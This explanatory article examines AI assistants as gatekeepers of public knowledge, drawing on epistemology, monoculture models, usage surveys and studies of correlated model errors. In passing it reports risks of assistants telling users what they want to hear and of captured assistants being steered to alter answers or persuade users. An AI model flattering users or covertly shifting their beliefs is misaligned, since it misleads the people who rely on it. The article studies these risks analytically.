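# AI assistants as gatekeepers of information and single points of failure for public knowledge

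## The worry and the reasoning behind it

An AI assistant is a conversational AI system, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks for a user. Suppose a woman asks one whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. She gets a few clear sentences and may well stop there. An older search engine would have given her a page of links to a health service, a pharmacy chain, a forum and a newspaper. She would have had to choose among them, and she might have noticed that they disagreed.

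In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) describe the change as a move from a ranked list of sources, which users compare for themselves, to a single synthesis that hides how the system selected and weighed the evidence. Many search engines have moved in this direction and now show an AI-written summary above their list of links.

A gatekeeper is a person, firm or system that decides which information reaches the public. Newspaper editors are gatekeepers, and so are the people who design rankings. An assistant's developer is in a stronger position than either, because the same system selects the sources and writes the text, and the reader does not see what it left out. People increasingly use assistants for everyday questions, and a few companies supply most assistants. If that continues, one assistant could become a single point of epistemic failure, a source so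 many people rely on that its error, corruption or loss would damage the knowledge of all of them at once.

### Dependence on others is normal

People rely on somebody or something for nearly all of what they believe, which weakens the crude version of the worry, that they should not rely on a machine for their beliefs. Philosophers use the term epistemic dependence for relying on others for knowledge that one cannot check oneself. The standard treatment is John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Hardwig believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of the carburettor, and he has evidence for neither. A layperson in his position has not done the research, may lack the ability to do it, and may not understand the results. Hardwig argues that the belief can still be rational if the layperson has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for it.

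Experts also have to rely on what other people know. Hardwig cites a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. Someone who insisted on checking everything personally would have beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested".

Hardwig's account shows where a fault could enter, although dependence alone is not one. A chain of authority has to end with someone who holds the evidence. A patient who doubts a cardiologist can ask other physicians, and is then still dependent, but on more than one person. A layperson may reasonably refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is giving in to peer pressure.

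An assistant can weaken all of these safeguards. Asking the second physician adds little if she consulted the same assistant as the first. A user can rarely tell whose interests shaped an answer. Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that language models, the systems on which assistants run, pass on information reliably without grasping the reasons for it. Hila also argues that this reliability gives people less incentive to understand things for themselves. If Hila is right, even a correct assistant weakens the end of the chain, because fewer people will hold the evidence.

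### From misinformation to monoculture

Early work on the ethics of assistants gave this problem little room. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a book-length study written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind and Google, devote their sixteenth chapter to misinformation and name four risks:

- Users may trust assistants too much and accept false statements.
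- Assistants may tell users what they want to hear and so entrench their ideologies.
- Large volumes of inaccurate text may erode trust in shared knowledge.
- Propagandists may use assistants to run covert influence campaigns.

The list does not include single points of failure. The passage on polluted information ends with a brief mention of homogenisation, a fall in the variety of information, ideas or wording across a population. As AI-written material fills the web, more people may turn to assistants to cope with it, and may then all encounter the same sort of ideas. Another passage describes nearly the opposite risk. Assistants that adapt to each user's preferences could cause fragmentation, the loss of shared knowledge when groups or individuals each receive a different account of the world.

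The remedies in the chapter mostly target false or slanted content. Developers could stop assistants from expressing political opinions, build detectors for synthetic media, make assistants cite sources, limit personalisation and prompt users to think critically. Companies and governments could restrict political uses, label AI-written content and support public education. Limiting personalisation would reduce fragmentation by giving people more similar answers, but it could also expose more of them to the same errors.

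Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) discuss homogenisation in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, which shares four authors with the 2024 study. They write about AI agents that pursue knowledge-related goals without constant supervision and, in doing so, change the information that everyone else finds. If developers train these agents on overlapping data and for similar objectives, and most people rely on them, Marchal and colleagues expect "epistemic monocultures" that favour certain ways of gathering information, framing problems and weighing evidence. (In a monoculture, many people or institutions rely on the same system or on systems that behave alike.) They add that if the best agents run on proprietary data, the result may be "outsized influence over public discourse". They also describe how a falsehood could appear to have several sources, as when one agent reports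 a fictional story about a company's collapse as news and other agents repeat the report.

Their remedies would require the agent to prove its competence before wide release, lay out its reasoning so that others can show it to be wrong, and be honest about the limits of its knowledge. They also want technical systems that record where information came from, and "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's own resilience. Most of these remedies concern quality, but an agent could pass every test of competence and honesty and still be the only source anyone consults.

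### Three ways to fail

*Shared error* can occur without bad intent. If an assistant gives an outdated dose or a wrong date, everyone who asks gets the same mistake or a similar one. Switching to a second assistant helps only to the extent that the two don't have correlated errors, meaning that they don't tend to make mistakes on the same questions and in the same direction. Some shared errors are hard to recognize as errors. Abiri and Towfigh (2026), in *Epistemic Subordination*, argue that because the training data are mostly English-language and Western, models treat the majority's way of knowing as the default and every other as a deviation. In their view, later adjustments change a model's outputs but not that foundation, and the communities this disadvantages cannot afford to train their own model.

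*Capture* occurs when an owner, government or outside group controls an information source and uses it for its own ends. Whoever controls an assistant can alter its answers on one topic and leave the rest accurate, so a good general record is poor evidence that nobody has altered the answers on a particular topic. Hardwig's grounds for refusing to defer apply in full here, but a user can act on them only after learning that somebody has an interest in the answer.

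*Loss of access* can result from an outage, a price rise, a ban or a bankruptcy. The harm depends on what alternatives remain. A student who still has a textbook loses an afternoon, but a profession that has stopped training people to work without AI loses far more. Marchal and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which people depend completely on AI agents for expertise in fields that humans can no longer follow.

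Better accuracy reduces shared error but does not reduce the risk of capture. It may also make loss of access more harmful, because people have little reason to maintain alternatives to a very good assistant.

### The arithmetic of shared error

If 1,001 people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, about 300 of them will be wrong on a typical question, with a different mix of people wrong each time. The chance that a majority is wrong on a given question is less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, and it explains why a vote or a market can be more accurate than any of its members.

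If all 1,001 people instead copy an assistant that is right 95% of the time, each person's error rate drops from 30% to 5%. But the majority, which used to be right almost always, is now wrong on 5% of questions, and nobody disagrees on those questions. That matters because people usually discover that something needs checking when someone disagrees.

Copying is much better for someone deciding which tablets to take, because she acts on her own belief and gets no benefit from a majority that nobody has polled. Independence is better when a group decides together, as in an election or a scientific field.

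A majority vote can be right even when some people copy an assistant's mistake. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a question the assistant gets wrong, and those who ignore it are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another. If 230 people copy the assistant, the majority will still be right almost every time. If 300 copy it, the majority will usually be wrong. On these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be wrong than right once somewhat more than a quarter of people copy the assistant.

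Real sources are neither fully independent nor identical, and a standard formula covers the cases in between. Suppose n sources each give a numerical estimate, their errors all have the same variance, and every pair of errors has the same correlation r. The variance of their average is then the variance of one estimate multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. Averaging m independent estimates would divide the variance by m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent sources:

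n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 1,000 sources, the formula gives about 5 independent sources when r is 0.2 and about 1.25 when r is 0.8. Even a correlation of 0.01 reduces the 1,000 to 91. Adding more sources barely helps because the result can never exceed 1/r, so even a million sources with a correlation of 0.2 count as no more than five. These figures are only a guide, since the formula describes averages rather than votes and real correlations vary from pair to pair. But they show why a large number of users, websites or competing assistants is weak evidence of variety.

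### How sensible choices add up badly

A monoculture can do harm even without an accident. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this with a model of hiring. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms but which neither can see. To rank the candidates, each firm uses either its own human evaluator or an algorithm. The algorithm's ranking is less noisy than an evaluator's private ranking, but it is identical for both firms. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

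If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own evaluator would have given a fresh opinion about who was best among the remaining candidates. The theorem requires two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the top candidate, the first choice on either list must still be better, on average, than the second choice on the same list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will adopt whatever the other does, even though the two firms together would have hired better people with human evaluators. An almost perfect algorithm would not cause this harm, because the firms would hire the two best candidates.

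Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, show that selfish choices yield at least half the total value of the best arrangement, with any number of firms and sources of advice. (This is Robert Kleinberg; the earlier paper is by Jon.) Of the people who would be hired in the best arrangement, firms earlier in the queue may already hire candidates worth half the total value, which is enough to meet the bound. If they don't, candidates worth at least half remain available, and firms could hire them by switching to the advice they would have used in the best arrangement. In equilibrium no firm gains by switching, so the firms must already be doing at least that well.

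Kleinberg and colleagues call this reassuring. Half is a lot to lose, but it is the worst case. The guarantee assumes that every source is more likely to rank a given pair of candidates correctly than wrongly. It weakens as sources become systematically biased and disappears if the bias is unlimited, which makes it hard to apply to the slant that Abiri and Towfigh describe.

The hiring results apply only partly to beliefs, because two people can believe the same truth without getting in each other's way, while two firms cannot hire the same person. The results are most relevant to activities where people gain by spreading out, such as choosing research problems, investments or news stories, and have little bearing on factual questions such as whether ibuprofen raises blood pressure.

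Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, quote Peterson's definition of knowledge collapse, a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to humans, and connect it to two assumptions. The first is that language models produce a narrower range of material than they were trained on. The second is that their answers are easier to get than a library's, so people use other sources less often. Under these assumptions, views outside the narrow range drop out of circulation, and the range may shrink again if later models learn from text that people wrote with AI help.

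The loop can run without anyone publishing AI-written text. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes the article by hand. The list goes back into circulation, and no detector would catch it. The same paper notes that writers who all read Google's top results converge too, though AI makes derivative articles much cheaper to produce. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) appraises a model in which AI replaces human effort without replenishing the knowledge that effort used to produce. It calls the risk of collapse real but conditional. The outcome depends on how sharply people cut their own effort when AI help arrives, which the model does not measure.

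### One norm or many

Homogenisation and fragmentation look like contradictory fears. A model of writing style shows how the same technology could produce either. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, give each writer a preferred style r. In every round the writer moves part of the way toward a blend of that preference and the assistant's style q:

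(1 − λ)r + λq

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the pressure to conform. The comparison is between a shared assistant that never changes, a shared assistant that developers keep retraining on what people write, and personal assistants. For personal assistants, ρ is the share of each update that comes from the individual writer, and the rest comes from the whole population.

All three arrangements reach a stable state. If everyone feels the same pressure, a shared assistant leaves any two writers with (1 − λ) of the difference between their preferred styles. Retraining moves the common norm but does not bring writers closer together. With personal assistants, the fraction is (1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ). At λ = 0.8, a shared assistant preserves a fifth of the difference, a half-personalised one (ρ = 0.5) preserves a third, and a fully personalised one preserves all of it. A fixed shared assistant erases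 the difference entirely only when λ is 1.

Thejaswi and colleagues also let writers choose how far to conform. Writers then conform too much because each ignores the value of a distinctive voice to everyone else. If nobody values distinctiveness, the convergence is just useful standardisation.

Unlike styles, beliefs can be true or false, and a population gains nothing by continuing to disagree about whether vaccines cause autism. Still, if beliefs respond to assistants roughly as styles do, more personalisation would reduce homogenisation but increase fragmentation. It would not remove shared errors. Two people could get answers that differ in tone and political slant but contain the same wrong figure, because the same model produced both. If they compared answers, the different wording might even lead them to take the figure as confirmed.

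### The case for a shared assistant

The arithmetic above assumes that members of the public think independently, but people already copy newspapers, relatives, teachers and one another. Suppose that on 10 questions in every 100 a popular myth misleads most of the 1,001, so their majority is wrong on those 10. An assistant that is wrong on only 5 would then improve accuracy for the group as well as for each member. The errors an assistant would spread should therefore be compared with the errors the public already shares, and on many factual subjects a good assistant could plausibly spread fewer. A central source also speeds up correction, because a developer who fixes a wrong answer fixes it for everyone who asks from then on, while a myth in old textbooks may last a generation.

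Marchal and colleagues warn of the risks, but they also make much of the case for assistants. An assistant well grounded in fact could act as an "epistemic backstop" that flags fallacies and false claims in political speech as people hear them. It could also narrow gaps in expertise. Hardwig admitted that by asking the right questions he could catch only the more obvious quacks. An assistant can explain jargon to a patient or client, help them check whether a broker earns a commission on the product he recommends, and suggest what to ask next. People who never had a doctor or lawyer in the family have the most to gain. Marchal and colleagues also expect agents to check claims and images at scale, to argue the minority view in a group that agrees too quickly, and to help record oral traditions that archives have missed. The last two uses would add variety to public knowledge.

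This case is strongest against the fear of shared error and weakest against capture, because a backstop that many people trust is an attractive target for anyone who wants to deceive them. The backstop also depends on some people continuing to find things out for themselves. Rogers' paradox, an older result about social learning, is that copying, which takes less effort than learning, spreads until people are on average no better off than if each had learned alone. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) summarises a simulation by Collins and colleagues (2026) in which the paradox still held when people could copy an AI system that tracked the population's average. It no longer held once people could override the AI and relearn for themselves after a copied answer failed. That is compatible with a very popular assistant, provided its users find out when an answer has failed, as they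 soon will with a recipe but may never do with a claim about a distant war.

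## Surveys: how much people rely on assistants for information

The effect of assistants on public knowledge depends on how many people get information from them, and for what. Survey estimates vary widely depending on whether the question is about information in general, news, or AI search summaries (the AI-written answers above search results). By late summer 2026, about four in ten people in six countries used AI to get information in a given week, and more than half saw AI search summaries, but only about one in ten used AI for news.

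### General information

The most detailed figures come from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at the University of Oxford. Its *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026) uses an online survey that the polling company YouGov ran in August and September 2026. The survey covered about 2,000 people in each of nine countries: Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the UK and the US. Comparisons over time exclude Australia, Finland and Norway, which were not in all three annual surveys.

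| Share of respondents in the six countries | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a standalone AI system in the last week | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| Used AI to get information in the last week | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| Used AI for news in the last week | 3% | 6% | 9% |

*AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), an article for the journalism site Nieman Lab, breaks down "getting information" for the same six countries: 24% of respondents had researched a topic, 20% had asked for advice and 18% had asked factual questions.

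Across all nine countries, 75% of people who asked assistants factual questions trusted the answers. These people had chosen to ask, so they probably trust assistants more than others do. The two figures cover different sets of countries, but if they can be combined, roughly one adult in seven asks an assistant factual questions and trusts the answers.

However, people use assistants more for convenience than because they trust them. When asked why they use AI, 64% chose faster and easier answers, 56% chose being able to interact in ordinary language, and only 21% said they get more reliable information from AI than from other sources. (Simon does not specify whether these shares cover six countries or nine.) Speed is not the kind of reason Hardwig had in mind for deferring to an expert, but many people may pick the fastest of several sources they already consider good enough, as they do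 when they look up a word in the nearest dictionary.

### AI search summaries

Many people who never open an assistant still read AI-written answers. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 57% of respondents had seen or engaged with an AI search summary in the last week. This figure, again, comes without a stated number of countries. By March 2026, Google had introduced its version, AI Overviews, in all of the several dozen markets in the institute's annual news survey except France.

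American figures are higher, partly because the survey question doesn't specify a time period. In an August 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, 77% of US adults said they see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). The share who say they see them often or extremely often rose from 45% in 2025 to 59%. Eddy notes that the summaries may have become more common, or people may have noticed them more.

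Such surveys can miss exposure, since someone who mistakes a summary for an ordinary search result will not report it. In Pew's survey, 9% were not sure how often they saw one. People may also see a summary without reading it. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) covers an earlier Pew survey, from February 2026, in which 60% of US adults said they read AI summaries and 49% said they used chatbots. By those figures, more Americans get AI-written answers from a search engine, usually without asking for them, than from a chatbot they chose to use.

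### News

Far fewer people use AI assistants for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its annual *Digital News Report*, puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10% worldwide, up from 7% in 2025. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. Growth came mostly from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe. Tobitt's *Publishing trends for 2026* (2026) reports weekly use of 14% in South Korea, 6% in the US and 4% in the UK, with no growth in the US or UK.

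Pew found higher and growing use in the US. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier. Another 20% did so rarely, and 65% never did. Only 1% preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news. The two American figures are compatible, because a person who "sometimes" gets news from a chatbot may not have done so in the past week. But the surveys differ on whether use is growing, and the later date of Pew's survey may explain only part of the difference.

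People use assistants for news far less than for general information, partly because they have to think of a question first, and nobody asks about an earthquake they haven't heard of. On social media, they come across news while doing something else. The most common way of using chatbots for news, reported by 42% of users, is to ask a follow-up question, which suggests that many users hear of an event elsewhere and turn to the assistant to understand it.

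Distrust is also a factor. Only 20% of the public trust news from chatbots. The share is 44% among people who use them and 17% among those who don't. Google withholds AI Overviews from some news searches, particularly on breaking stories, and shows links to original reporting instead.

Some of the gap may come from how people label what they do. Someone who asks an assistant why petrol has become more expensive may report that as researching a topic, though a journalist would call the answer news. The two kinds of use have also grown at similar rates. In the six countries, use for information rose to about 3.5 times its 2024 level by 2026, and use for news tripled.

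For now, editors and social media feeds largely decide which events people hear about, while assistants have a growing role in explaining them. Assistants also have some influence over which news sources people believe, since about a third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to judge how reliable a source is. The Reuters Institute found that this use ranks highly in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is poor. An independent assistant could be very useful there, but that also gives a government a reason to want to control it.

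### Whether people still use other sources

A widely used assistant is much less dangerous if its users also consult other sources. Simon reports that people who use AI for information say they now use both news and search engines less, with a larger drop for search. This fits an assumption behind knowledge collapse, that easy answers draw people away from other sources.

Seven in ten US adults still get news from search engines at least sometimes, often to check whether a story is true, according to *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026). But a search engine is a less independent check than it used to be, because someone who doubts an assistant's answer and searches for the same question may well find another AI-written answer at the top of the page.

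In 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through to news sources from AI chatbots, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media. These percentages include people who do not use each service for news, so the comparison makes chatbots look worse than they are. Only 9% of respondents in those markets used chatbots for news, which means roughly four in nine of these users say they always or often click through. Because the published figures are rounded, the true share could be between 37% and 53%.

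Those who do click through from a chatbot are also more likely than search or social media users to say that they want to verify the news or learn about its source. But people who use chatbots for news are unusually engaged with it. The Reuters Institute found that 18% of the heaviest news consumers use chatbots for news, compared with only 7% of those who get news once a day. If people with less interest in news start using assistants, they may not have the same habit of checking.

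Self-reports of clicking are also unreliable, because people forget and may exaggerate how often they check sources to sound responsible. Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, instead analysed records of Google use in March 2025 and found that people who encountered an AI summary were less likely to follow links to other websites than people who did not. This was not an experiment, and some of the difference may arise because Google shows summaries for questions that a few sentences can answer.

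According to the Reuters Institute's predictions for 2026, search engines sent publishers about a third fewer visitors in 2025, and the news executives it surveyed expected a further drop of 43% within three years. The second figure is a forecast by people with a lot to lose, and neither figure isolates the effect of AI. A lost visit also doesn't always leave someone worse informed, since a reader who only wants the date of an election can get it from a summary. The greater risk is to original reporting, which publishers fund partly with advertising and subscriptions that depend on visits. If they cut back, assistants and search engines will have less to summarise, and readers will have fewer places to check an answer.

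### A few providers

Most of this use goes to very few companies. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in total. PPC Land reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (October 2026) that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier. The two totals are not directly comparable, because a monthly count includes people who opened the app only once that month.

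Simon and colleagues found that 34% of respondents used ChatGPT weekly, up from 22% in 2025. In total, 51% used any standalone AI system, so about two-thirds of weekly AI users used ChatGPT. But weekly users use about two systems on average, so many could compare answers, though comparing is less useful if the systems tend to make the same mistakes.

Web traffic data provide a check on surveys that doesn't rely on people's memory. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, published in June 2026, uses estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb to count visitors to the websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, counting each person once. In the countries of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative, the average share of the population visiting at least one of the three sites rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026. In Singapore, the share reached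 63%.

The OECD researchers say that these three sites account for essentially all web traffic to chatbots. Their reason is that people who visit other chatbots almost always visit one of the three as well. So hardly anyone uses only a smaller provider, but the count does not measure how much time people spend with each provider or how much they trust it. It also excludes AI built into other products, including AI search summaries. Google supplies both Gemini and AI Overviews, so a person who checks one against the other is still relying on a single company.

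### Use and dependence

Nearly all of these figures measure use, but assistants can be a single point of epistemic failure only if people depend on them. Someone who asked an assistant only for the capital of Mongolia counts towards the 38% as much as someone who asks it about every symptom and every bill. The risk depends on whether users would notice a wrong answer and where they would go if the assistant were unavailable.

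The best available surveys suggest that people depend little on AI for news so far. Only 1% of respondents call AI their main source, and only 1% of Americans prefer chatbots. Even among those who use chatbots for news, only 24% say chatbots are the first place they go for most things. Dependence is harder to judge for general information, where people's questions are often private and practical, and nobody else may ever see the answer or correct it.

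Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information there at least sometimes. Presumably they already knew the correct information or found it elsewhere, which is a sign that other sources still work. But a survey cannot count the errors that users believed, which are the harmful ones.

### A default source of facts

People could still come to depend on assistants later. *'AI Snake Oil' author sees chatbots evolving into a 'truth oracle'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on an October 2026 talk by Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and co-author of *AI Snake Oil*. Narayanan expects that in about a decade chatbots will be the default place to settle factual questions, such as who is running for office. He leaves contested questions to journalists.

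Narayanan argues that assistants no longer rely on a language model alone, because they can also search the web, retrieve documents and write code to analyse data. Mistakes that were common a year earlier have become rare, he says, and he expects public opinion to catch up, as it did when Wikipedia went from a suspect reference to a respected one. Some users of X already settle arguments by asking its assistant, Grok, and Narayanan said that most of those who do so are conservatives with little trust in established media. He said of his forecast, "I'm not saying it's inevitable. I'm not saying it's a good thing."

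In 2026 most people were far from depending on AI assistants for information, at least about politics. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) found that only 8% of US adults were using chatbots to get information about the midterm elections shortly before they took place. But use of assistants for information more than tripled in two years, so reliance on them could grow a lot in ten. If people choose assistants mostly for convenience, they may come to depend on them before the assistants are reliable enough to justify it.

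The comparison with Wikipedia is helpful but incomplete. Wikipedia also became a shared source for an enormous number of people, but its readers can check a public edit history to see what changed in an article and when. Users of an assistant have no such history to consult if its answer to a question changes.

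## Controlled tests: whether models share errors and whether users adopt their views

Checking one assistant against another helps only if they make different mistakes, and researchers have tested how often they do.

### When two models are both wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests to show that when two models both get a question wrong, they pick the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, where 71 models had answered 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. On the leaderboard from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, where 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options, the figure was 42%, against about 13%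 by chance.

Models agreed more in their errors when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. Better models make fewer mistakes, but asking another good model is less likely to catch the ones that remain. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade the others, it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models weaker than itself. A user who asks a second assistant to check the first one's answer may likewise have a shared mistake confirmed.

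They also simulated the kind of hiring market that Kleinberg and Raghavan analysed in theory. Each of 20 firms picked a model at random to rank real CVs and interviewed the top quarter. About a fifth of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas fewer than one in 300 would have got none if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of that fifth may have been unsuited to the job, so shared error may not explain the whole gap.

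### Agreement compared with what?

Random guessing is a weak baseline for shared errors, because exam writers choose wrong options that look right, and students who have never met often pick the same one. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which shares an author, Garg, with the earlier study, reanalyzed the same two leaderboards with a more demanding baseline. It used a method from educational testing to estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each answer option, then measured how much agreement those estimates left unexplained. On Helm, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

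That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers, so the method would count a blind spot shared by all the models as a hard question. Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem by analysing OpenAI's models alone. These models presumably have a lot in common, yet their errors looked almost unrelated until the researchers added other companies' models. The paper also proves that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. Jo and colleagues could not settle whether the Helm models are a monoculture. They concluded that some monoculture exists among the models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, because those models clustered more by developer than by the subjects they were good at.

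The cause of the agreement hardly matters to someone checking an answer. If both assistants fail because the question is hard, the second still doesn't catch the mistake. The baseline matters more for judging whether assistants have made public knowledge more uniform than it would otherwise be. Neither study compares assistants with the sources people used before, such as a doctor, an encyclopedia or a neighbour, which would be the most useful comparison for that question.

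A test on forecasts shows how misleading a correlation can be without a good baseline. For *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which barely changed when Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise. By the formula for effective independent sources, they would count as about 1.2 sources.

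But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so the same outcome goes into every model's error. Two forecasters who always say 50%, for example, both have an error of −0.5 when the answer is yes and +0.5 when it is no. Their errors are perfectly correlated, although neither has expressed any view.

Even random numbers produce a high figure. Suppose two people each pick a number between 0 and 1 at random for every question, and half the questions resolve as yes. The shared outcome has a variance of 1/4, and each person's random pick adds a variance of 1/12. The correlation between their errors is therefore

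(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

Real forecasts carry information about the outcome, which changes the calculation, but a correlation of 0.77 alone cannot show that the models share mistakes. Spiro contrasts it with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that an earlier study reported between human forecasters. A fairer test would calculate the same correlation for human forecasters on these 568 questions.

### Answers to open-ended requests

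Many requests have no right answer, and the concern with these is that models will all give similar ones. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave language models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists to score how similar two answers were, with 1 as the highest score. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on which two models were compared. Asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". In the study's best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and the answers appeared to form two groups, one about a river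 and one about a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that much of this similarity arises because the answers respond to the same request. Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, and those score only about 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs passed 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found little support for the two groups, since 90% of the answers that Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 of their models used the river and only 3% used weaving. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

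A smaller effect remains, since pairs of answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, and one metaphor does dominate. More variety is also fairly easy to get. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. Nobody knows whether people would give more varied answers, because writers have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but they suspected that language models had written most of them.

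*The One-Word Census* avoids the dispute over similarity scores and includes a human comparison. Parikh (2026) asked 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to name one member of each of 95 categories in a single word, and also to pick any word in English. Most models answered each request eight times. Oak made up 95% of the trees they named, and "serendipity" made up 46% of the words they picked freely. Researchers had earlier recorded which examples people name for 20 of the categories, and the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of them. None of these answers is an error, and agreement on a question like naming a tree is harmless. But the results suggest that switching to another company's current model often brings little variety.

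One possible reason is that the models learn from similar text. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) took a model that had only been through pretraining, the initial stage of learning from an enormous body of text, and trained it further on a small set of instructions. One of their examples compared time to a sandwich, but the model did not pick up the comparison and used a river in 48% of its metaphors about time. It adopted the sandwich only after five to seven repetitions of the example. Fortier and colleagues infer that later training mostly reveals preferences the model already has, so companies may find this kind of convergence hard to remove after pretraining.

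### Whether forecasters have followed the models

Shared errors matter to the public only if people adopt them. Spiro looked for signs of such adoption in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved slightly towards what the models would later predict, with a correlation of 0.20, but they also moved towards what eventually happened, as one would expect when evidence comes in. After controlling for that, Spiro found no significant influence from the models.

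This is weak evidence that the models had no influence. The test had about 23% power, so about three times in four it would miss an influence as large as the one Spiro estimated. Metaculus forecasters also have little reason to copy a model, because their combined forecasts were more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models.

In a further study, Spiro compared the subjects on which people and models overestimated the chance of a "yes". Across five subjects, the correlation between the two patterns was 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards. Spiro suggests that the models had learned human biases from human writing. If so, an assistant would tend to confirm a mistake its user was already inclined to make. That is plausible, but there were only five subjects, and the later period included only eight questions on technology. The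 change could easily be due to chance, according to a permutation test.

### Learning from an assistant

Experiments that randomly assign people to use an assistant give clearer evidence. Some test a model that just answers questions, and these are the better guide to everyday use. In others, researchers instruct the model to change people's minds, which better indicates what a captured assistant might do.

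The results for everyday use are fairly encouraging. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials with nearly 2,900 people in the UK. Participants rated true and false statements about four political issues, researched two of the issues with either a chatbot or a search engine, and then rated the statements again. After the research, they believed more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones on the issues they had researched. According to the AI Security Institute, the UK government body where several of the researchers work, the gains were almost identical for chatbots and search. The gains were similar even when the researchers prompted the chatbots to be more persuasive. The trials compared beliefs before and after a research session, so they don't show how long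 the gains last.

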